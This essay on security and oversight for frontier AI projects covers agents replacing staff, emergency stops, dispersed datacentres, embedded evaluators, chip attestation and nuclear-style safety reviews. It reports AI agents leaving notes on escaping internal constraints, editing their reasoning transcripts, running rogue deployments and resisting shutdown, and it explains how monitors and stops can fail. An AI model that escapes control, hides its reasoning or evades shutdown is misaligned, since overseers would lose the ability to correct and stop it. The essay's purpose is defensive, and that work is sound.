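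A company can run its own copy of public software and still keep most of the benefit of the software's wide use. It would build the copy from source code, remove features it doesn't need, and report any flaws it finds to the original's maintainers. It would also delay routine updates so that other users have time to notice a planted flaw. With xz Utils, two weeks would have been too short a delay, but two months would have been enough. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long and would need a faster review.

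Some software inside a weight enclave may be so specialised that the company has to write it itself. The company could then publish the parts that reveal nothing about its defences and pay outside specialists to examine the rest. It could also run a sample of its safety tests on both its own tool and a public one, and investigate any difference in the results.

### AI agents in place of staff

A foreign intelligence service can't bribe or blackmail a program, so each job that passes from a person to an AI agent seems to leave one fewer person to recruit. Developers are already handing over much of their research, though they do it for speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from the companies, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* adds more. All the figures below are self-reported.

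| Company | Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code added to its codebase that Claude wrote | More than 90% (November 2026) | – |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour in research | 5.7 (November 2026) | – |
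| OpenAI | Estimated agent success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours | 46% (October 2026) | 23% (March 2026) |
| OpenAI | The same for tasks of four to eight hours | 35% (October 2026) | 13% (March 2026) |

Claude "leads" work when it completes most of it from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve. Each company chose its own measures, so the figures are not comparable, and an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. People at both companies still set the overall direction and decide whether to start a large run or release a model.

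Replacing staff with AI agents is a weak defence against recruitment unless a company replaces nearly everyone. If each employee has a 1% chance of working for a foreign service, a company that cuts its staff from 1,000 to 100 still has a 63% chance of employing a spy. The remaining staff would also oversee more powerful AI agents, so each would be a more valuable recruit.

The drawback for safety is that fewer people see what the models are doing. An OpenAI team, for example, noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after other models have filtered and summarised the rest. If a serious incident produced 5,000 flags that needed a person's attention, reviewers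 would take almost two years to read them at the normal rate, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

Cutting staff greatly increases the amount of agent work each remaining person has to oversee. Suppose a research group has 100 people, its agents do 5.7 workdays per person each day, and an agent's workday can fully replace a person's. If the company cuts the group to 50 people and keeps total work the same, each person has to oversee 12.4 agent workdays a day, up from 5.7.

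Better testing of the agents can't yet make up for the missing observers. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish deployed models from one that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned. An agent may also try to help its successors. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints.

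A company can get much of the security benefit by taking away employees' sensitive permissions without dismissing them. For example, an AI agent with narrow, temporary permissions could move the model's weights between machines, so no engineer would need standing access to them. The engineers could still read the logs, question the results and stop the work. A spy among them would learn something from the logs but could not copy or alter the model.

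That arrangement protects safety only if people actually check the agents. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies list the decisions they will always reserve for people, such as large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. They also propose that companies plant flaws, such as backdoored code, in the agents' work and measure how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Companies have tested their AI monitors this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

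Competition will make these checks hard to keep. Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person, so without the wait they would finish in a fifth of the time. A competing company will be tempted to remove the wait, and could cite the threat of foreign spies as its reason.

### The always/never problem

A nuclear weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, in which a measure that serves one requirement often undermines the other. For example, spreading weapons among many bases and submarines makes it likely that some will survive a surprise attack, but it also creates more weapons that could have an accident and more crews who could fire one without permission.

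In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. One of the bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and an engineer who later studied the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The bomber was in the air because the United States kept some of its nuclear force flying at all times, so that a surprise attack on its airfields could not destroy all of it.

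In 1962 the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks, known as permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denied it. Even if Blair was wrong, people whose job is to keep a system ready have a reason to weaken a lock that might stop it. Engineers told to keep a training run going through an attack would have a similar reason to exempt the run from an emergency stop.

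Unlike a warhead, a misaligned model might resist being shut down by copying itself, altering the software that stops it or persuading a member of staff to leave it running. An AI project therefore needs a more reliable "never" than a nuclear force does.

An AI research project can probably tolerate an unnecessary stop. If it stops for a day, it usually loses one day, whereas a country that can't launch its weapons during an attack may lose its only means of deterrence. Leaders who believe they are in a race for decisive power would consider the lost day more serious, so they should settle the rules for stopping before the race feels close.

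### Spare copies and dispersed sites

The case for spare sites depends on how easily an attacker could disable a datacentre. Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. Gladstone claims that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion datacentre for six months to a year. Outsiders can't check the figure because the published study leaves out how the attack would work. They can more easily check that many critical parts come mostly or only from China and that some have waiting lists of several years, so repairs could be slow.

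A company that runs its model at several sites could keep running it after losing one, but would have more sites to shut down if the model proved dangerous. The table uses an assumed 50% chance that an attack disables any one site and an assumed 1% chance that a shutdown order fails there, with all outcomes independent.

| Sites running the model | Chance that an attack disables all of them | Chance that a shutdown order misses at least one |
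|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 18% |

On these invented figures, the first few extra sites protect much better against attack and make the system only slightly harder to shut down. Going from five sites to 20 lowers the chance of losing everything by about three percentage points, but raises the chance of a failed shutdown by 13. A real attacker would probably try the same method everywhere, so extra sites would help less than the table shows. A misaligned model could also spread again from a single missed copy.

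Automatic recovery can also make a system harder to stop. Large training runs often crash, so companies use software that restarts failed work from the latest checkpoint without waiting for an engineer. That software may not distinguish a job that a safety monitor has stopped from one whose chips have failed, so it could restart a dangerous model within minutes, without any action by the model. This is an inference from how such software works, and no developer has reported it happening with a dangerous model.

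Dispersal can also put a model beyond the reach of governments. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban on datacentres in submarines and bunkers, mainly to make states more confident that rivals were not developing AI in secret. Such sites would be hard for saboteurs to reach, but also for inspectors and officials enforcing an order to stop. Two American bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers over AI. An order under either would be of limited use if officials did not know where every copy of a model was.

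A project can prepare for the loss of a datacentre without running more copies of its model. Much of the danger that Gladstone describes comes from parts that take a long time to replace, so the project could stockpile electrical transformers and generators, which can't run a model by themselves. It could also store encrypted copies of the weights at other sites and split the key among custodians, so that no stored copy can run until several of them agree. Recovery would then take hours or days instead of minutes. The project would also need a register of every copy, running or stored, and regular timed drills in which it shuts down a whole site.

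### Systems that need permission to keep running

OpenAI's Control Room is a central service that can halt models across the company's research systems. According to The Insider, every research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from the service before it produces an answer. If staff or a monitor have stopped the job, the service denies permission. A copy that recovery software restarts as part of the same job would also be denied. Most emergency stops instead send an order, which may get lost or arrive too late.

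After a decision to intervene, the model can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds, because the software briefly stores permissions it has already received. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 1,750 more tokens in that time. OpenAI says it wants to cut the delay to zero. Deciding to intervene may take much longer. In another incident, which Pistillo and colleagues describe, an OpenAI monitor flagged a model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

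If Control Room fails or comes under attack, OpenAI's systems block all requests to the models until the service recovers. This rule already applied to research on the most advanced models when The Insider published its report, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. Modern nuclear weapons use the same principle. They contain components called weak links, which fail in a fire before the heat can defeat the safety switches, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

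This design has a security drawback, because a state that wanted to delay OpenAI's research could attack Control Room instead of a dozen datacentres. The company also has to make sure that no model runs without permission, and says it constantly checks for this. If an engineer built a way round the service to keep work going during an outage, a misaligned model or an intruder could use it too.

A project could make the permission service harder to knock out by running five servers at separate sites and requiring at least three to agree before a model may run. An attacker would have to disable three servers to halt the research, and a model trying to keep running after a stop would have to take over three. Adding sites for the servers, unlike adding sites for copies of the model, protects the research from sabotage without making the model harder to stop.

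## Letting evaluators in without letting secrets out

OpenAI itself checks that no research model runs without Control Room's permission, and outsiders have to take its word. A project hardened against a foreign state would be even harder to check, because the rules that exclude spies also exclude inspectors. Outside evaluators need a way to test the company's claims without taking away information a spy would want or giving spies a way in.

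| Method | What it can establish | What the evaluator still can't see | New path for a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted evaluators work inside the secure site | Whether the company follows its own rules from day to day | Anything the company puts off limits or nobody mentions | Recruiting or hacking an evaluator |
| Company staff run the evaluator's tests | How the model behaves on questions the company didn't choose | Runs and settings that staff don't report | Malicious code in the test files |
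| The company releases results without the model | Whether its argument holds together | Most of the evidence behind the argument | Clues about the model's abilities and the company's defences |
| Chips attest to the code they ran | That a particular program ran on particular chips | What the other chips ran | Stolen signing keys, or messages hidden in the proofs |

### Evaluators at work inside the company

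In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his first step, in which each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished product. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI made a similar pledge within days.

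Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. The dates fit this argument. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, according to its *Updates* list, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack, in which that model took part, less than three weeks later.

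Apollo Research adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. An evaluator who can only question the model learns nothing about these procedures. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from this conclusion, but the Medicare breach and the test environments at Anthropic's partners support the conclusion too.

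Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design) remain off limits.

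Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's French-language report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That exception matters for safety because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in text, which would weaken every monitor that reads the chain of thought. An evaluator who didn't know about the change could keep trusting those monitors.

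Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who have a government's legal powers behind them. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

### Evaluators on an SL5 site

Anthropic's present arrangement would need changes to fit the SL5 draft, because the six evaluators would have to become custodians or work with an escort. An evaluator bound by the restrictions on custodians who leave might be unable to inspect another company, and evaluators are useful partly because they know several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to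 start small "rogue deployments" (copies that run without permission). METR did not think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down. It also credited the four companies with allowing more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

An escort creates a different problem, because employees may not speak freely about a danger while a colleague listens. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. METR has asked for private interviews with staff. A company could satisfy both sides by escorting evaluators around the machines and letting them interview staff privately in an ordinary office outside the hardened zones.

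The number of evaluators also affects security. If each custodian has a 1% chance of being compromised, as assumed earlier, adding six evaluators to a list of ten custodians raises the chance of at least one compromise from 10% to 15%. Adding six to a list of 100 raises it from 63% to 66%. But evaluators rarely need a custodian's full powers. A spy among them with access only to logs and approved tests would have little opportunity for sabotage.

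Interpretability work needs more access, because it takes place inside the weight enclaves. An evaluator with a new tool would have to wait for the company to test and sign it. A company that disliked the likely findings could delay approval indefinitely and blame security. This would be harder if evaluators were allowed to report publicly that a request was still pending after a fixed deadline.

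A rival developer would have the expertise to evaluate a model but is an awkward choice for on-site work. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies nearly agreed to test each other's models. Each could do useful work just by sending questions to the other's model and reading the answers, but neither is likely to let the other's staff onto its research network.

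### An evaluator as a target

A foreign service that can't break into a hardened company may try its evaluators instead. Security at METR has already failed twice in ways that show the risk. In March 2026, a METR researcher without access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. A flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for the key that gave it access to public AI models. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR (2026) explains that the theft did not stand out because its staff were used to seeing heavy usage and odd error messages from their own large tests.

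In May, METR received a warning that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to leading models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. In the same period, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching one of its databases. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes nobody stole sensitive information in either incident.

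These attackers were far less capable than those SL5 is meant to stop, and METR learned about the campaign in May only through an outside warning. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems.

METR already had careful rules for secrets, including six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the people evaluating it can see what it writes. Staff also learn to watch for less obvious leaks, such as a revealing calendar entry or a bet on a public prediction market. These rules limit what one employee can give away, but the leak in May came from a database containing data its owners didn't know was there.

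The safest remedy is to leave the material on the AI company's computers. METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's computers, so a break-in at METR would expose much less than if the team took its records home. The team also works apart from other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. Because the evaluators can't freely ask colleagues outside the team for a second opinion, it is more important that the team include several kinds of expert.

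### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators give the public no new information if they can't publish anything, however much access they have. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI also promised them independence. According to Reuters, people familiar with the later talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of its sources said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not fairly describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

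Anthropic has since set up three tiers of access. Evaluators at the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove material in certain categories. The top tier, which includes METR, adds access similar to an employee's. If METR thinks a removal goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is at the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

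The right to object protects the public only if evaluators are willing to use it. METR and Redwood Research went through a similar process in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI then removed non-public information from the report. The investigators said they had also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They admitted making some choices partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

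No contract can completely remove this pressure, because a company may not invite back an evaluator it finds too harsh. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September that called for evaluators to have control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A fixed term and payment from a fund that the company doesn't control would also help. Evaluators could also state, for every cut, whether it affects their conclusion. Readers needn't worry much about a removed chip count, but they would know to ask questions if the missing passage weakens the case for safety.

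### Tests run by the company's own staff

A company unwilling to admit outside evaluators can let them write the tests instead. The evaluators send in questions, instructions and a scoring method, and company staff run the tests on the isolated network and send back the results. This keeps the evaluators away from the machines, and the small result files fit easily under the cap on outgoing data.

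The evaluator has to trust the staff to follow the instructions and report everything. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 30% of complete test runs, and staff run the test five times. The chance of at least one clean run is 99.8%, so a company that reported only its best result could almost always make the model look safe. Staff could also change a setting, such as the amount of reasoning the model may do, without meaning to deceive. An evaluator in the room would notice a strange answer and follow it up at once, whereas one working by correspondence might wait days to ask the next question.

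A state that had hacked an evaluator could hide malicious code in the test files, for instance in the scoring program, knowing that the company would run it close to a powerful model. The company therefore has to screen these files like any other outside data. This lets its staff see the questions, which the evaluator may want to keep secret so that nobody can train the model to pass them. The evaluator could reduce this problem by sending many more questions than needed and waiting until the company has run them all to choose which ones count.

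### Results released without the model

The least intrusive method is to release documents about the model and answer questions about them. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way. One review, METR (2025), used internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on an earlier review in which METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version.

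Such a review can expose a weak argument or an unsupported claim, but it is much less able to expose a false statement or a problem the company hasn't noticed. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models internally, where some safeguards may be switched off. Chan also said that the AI tools investigators used to search the Hugging Face agents' records were extremely unreliable. A reviewer who depends on summaries from such tools could miss the same evidence as the company.

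A safety case gives the reviewer more to check because it has to connect each claim to its evidence. OpenAI has called for developers to make safety cases before frontier training begins. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a centralised government project to make one at fixed checkpoints before moving to the next stage, and would have an internal audit team examine how the project manages its risks.

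A safety case written before training can't include tests of the model itself. Evidence from smaller models helps, but much of the argument has to rest on containment: what the model could reach, who would notice if it misbehaved and how quickly staff could stop it. An independent reviewer could read the full account on site, while the public gets the main argument and the reviewer's verdict.

The company also has to decide how often to update its case. In 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse compared how much effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had to grow before each developer repeated its tests. OpenAI used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. Under these rules, a hundredfold increase would trigger six, three and two rounds of testing respectively. She recommends adding regular reports, such as quarterly ones, and a report whenever a model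 shows an ability from a list agreed in advance.

### Attestation as evidence

Attestation can replace some of the trust that staff-run tests require. It works in four steps:

1. The evaluator sends the company a test program and a fresh random number.
2. The chip calculates fingerprints of the firmware, the program and the model weights it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints, the random number and the test result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
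4. The evaluator uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones.

The random number stops the company from reusing an old result. If the evaluator issues one number per run and expects a result for each, the company also can't hide the failures. The fingerprint of the weights shows whether the model in use in August is the one that passed the test in June. The evaluator learns all this without seeing the weights.

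The evaluator learns nothing about chips that send no proof. If a company has 100,000 chips and 95,000 of them attest to approved work, the other 5,000 could be running anything, including 250 unmonitored copies of a model that needs 20 chips per copy. The evaluator needs a complete list of the company's chips to rule this out, perhaps from purchase records and physical counts. Attestation also can't show that a test was good or that the model didn't recognise it as a test.

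Today's chips are not ready for this job. Thiergart and colleagues find that checking which code runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor in the host computer. They add that chipmakers' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks. This exclusion matters more to an evaluator than to a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's physical security, because the company being evaluated owns the chips and can open them up.

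A spy could exploit attestation too. A state that stole a manufacturer's signing keys could forge proofs and conceal a tampered program. Each proof that leaves the site could also carry a few hidden bits of data, although a proof is only a few hundred bytes, so stealing a model this way would take a very long time. A rival who sees each new fingerprint can tell how often the company updates its model, but the company can prevent this by showing the fingerprints only to the evaluator.

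### What governments have asked for

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in late September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The one-page accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work, who may carry them out or what reviewers may publish. Evaluators and companies have instead settled these questions through negotiation, and each company can reach its own answers.

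The METR list includes some of what followed. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March. The OpenAI exercise is strong evidence that outsiders find faults a company has missed, though a three-week visit is less than the ongoing access that the September pledges described. The timing of publication also matters, because describing a hole in a monitor would help both a saboteur and the monitored model until the company fixes it.

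The European Commission has asked developers about their security practices, and the EU's AI Act also lets it demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, with access that may extend to source code. Unlike Anthropic's agreement with METR, these powers do not depend on the company's consent. The Commission would need to protect what it received at least as well as the developer did, or the secrets would be easier to steal from the Commission than from the developer.

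In the United States, Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common standard for companies to report how much of their AI research they have handed over to AI agents. Companies now publish such figures voluntarily and irregularly. They could report directly to the government, which would let them include details they can't safely publish. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

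*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) examines third-party assessment of both safety and security practices. It makes sense for the same auditors to assess both, because a security auditor working alone might approve a rule that blocks safety monitoring, and a safety auditor working alone might recommend a data feed that a spy could use.

### Transparency between rival states

A foreign government has more reason than METR to doubt a project, and the project has more reason to keep that government out. This conflict matters especially under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to learn much of this through espionage. But they also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand transparency, including inspections, so that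 a government doesn't attack a datacentre that only serves ordinary customers. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations.

They also suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting, though they call this idea speculative. An AI inspector would read a project's code and commands on site and send out a short verdict, such as whether the project was building a prohibited kind of AI. The company could erase the AI inspector afterwards, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw.

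The two states would first have to agree on an AI inspector that neither had corrupted. A backdoor could make it approve one side's forbidden project or hide stolen secrets in the wording of its verdicts. The states could build it together from openly published weights, limit its verdict to a single yes or no, and use attestation to confirm that the agreed version had run. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project set up a separate team to develop such verification technology, including checks built into chips. The team would have to start long before anyone wanted to sign an agreement.

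Wildeford and Delaney's objection, that a rival may not detect the step that should trigger an attack, applies to inspections as well as spying. Analysts can estimate a datacentre's power use from satellite images, but the same chips draw similar power whether they are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. A project could cross a dangerous threshold through a better training method, without a new building or more electricity. Code inspections could detect some of these improvements, but only on machines the inspectors know about.

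If a company reaches SL5, formal transparency would have to replace espionage. The record of the Open Skies Treaty is not encouraging, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. As a modest start, each government could declare its largest datacentres and let the other count the chips. This would reveal little about methods but make a hidden project harder to build.

### The nuclear industry's two-way review

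Nuclear power plants have long had to reconcile safety with security. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule, 10 CFR 73.58, that tells the operators of power reactors how to deal with conflicts between the two:

1. Before an operator changes the plant, its working conditions or its security, it assesses whether the change could harm safety or security, including the site's emergency plan.
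2. It applies this check to planned and unplanned changes alike, such as repairs, new procedures, different guard duties or restrictions on access.
3. If it finds a possible conflict, it informs the staff responsible and takes steps to compensate, so that the plant continues to meet both sets of requirements.

A new locked gate may slow an attacker but also delay an engineer who has to close a valve in an emergency, so the plant could give the engineers keys and time them on the route. Conversely, scaffolding for a safety repair may give an intruder a way over a fence, so the plant could post a guard there until the work ends.

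*The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24) gives similar advice to plants worldwide, though unlike the American rule it is not binding. An expert group wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which published it in 2010. The group points out that safety and security both aim to protect people and the environment, and that some features, such as a strong containment building, serve both. It also notes that safety specialists share their mistakes so that other plants can learn from them, while security specialists limit who knows about a weakness. The group wants the operator to manage safety and security together and the responsible authorities to coordinate.

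An AI company could adopt the procedure without waiting for a law, but two differences from the nuclear industry would weaken it. A nuclear operator has detailed legal requirements for both safety and security, so reviewers have a minimum to uphold for each. An AI company would have to set its own minimums and could lower them when they became inconvenient. A research network also changes thousands of times a day, far too often for a full assessment each time, so the company would need a short list of changes that always trigger one, such as any change that affects a monitor, a safety test, an emergency stop or an evaluator's access.

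### Reviewing the removal of chain of thought

Suppose a company's security team proposes to strip the chain of thought from everything that leaves a weight enclave. This would let the company lower the cap on outgoing data, which would slow a theft. It would also keep back reasoning text that can help a thief copy a model's abilities. METR puts hidden chain of thought in the second most sensitive of its four categories of company data, alongside the outputs of private models.

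The safety team would begin by listing who reads the reasoning now, which might include automated monitors in the wider network, engineers who investigate incidents, researchers who study misbehaviour and the embedded evaluators. Before the change takes effect, the company has to give each of them a replacement or openly accept the loss.

Next the company would measure how much each arrangement weakens its monitors. It could plant examples of known misbehaviour and count how many the monitors miss. The table uses invented figures and assumes that 500 copies of the model misbehave 20 times a month.

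| Arrangement | Copies running | Share missed | Missed cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside monitors read the reasoning | 500 | 10% | 2 |
| Outside monitors read only the answers | 500 | 40% | 8 |
| A new monitor inside the enclave reads the reasoning | 500 | 15% | 3 |
| The same, with the saved bandwidth used for more copies | 5,000 | 15% | 30 |

The monitor inside the enclave makes up for most of the loss. But if the research team then uses the saved bandwidth to run ten times as many copies, the company misses fifteen times as many cases as it did at the start. Reviewers should therefore approve the removal only together with the lower cap, and treat any later increase in the number of copies as a new change.

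On the earlier illustrative figures, 500 copies write about 90 kilobytes of reasoning a second, or 2.8 terabytes a year. That is little more than the model's weights take up, so storage cost is no reason to delete the reasoning. The company could keep it in a tamper-evident log inside the enclave and let investigators and evaluators search it there. The log needs strong protection, because the GovAI researcher Sam Manning told reporters that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to modify their reasoning transcripts.

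The security team would then review the safety team's conditions in the same way. A new monitor adds code beside the weights, and a search tool for evaluators adds another way to get data out. The security team could require signed code for both and limit how much text an evaluator may take away without a second person's approval. If the safety team asked to send every transcript to METR's own offices, the security team would have good reason to refuse, given what happened to METR's database in May.

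The two teams may still disagree, and the nuclear rule doesn't specify how to settle disputes. The company could let either team block a change until someone senior to both decides in writing, and give the embedded evaluators the right to read that decision. It should also agree in advance what happens if the monitor inside the enclave fails. The model could stop answering, or its reasoning could go to the old monitors until the repair is done. Stopping is safer for both security and AI safety, since a saboteur could otherwise disable the monitor to collect the reasoning.
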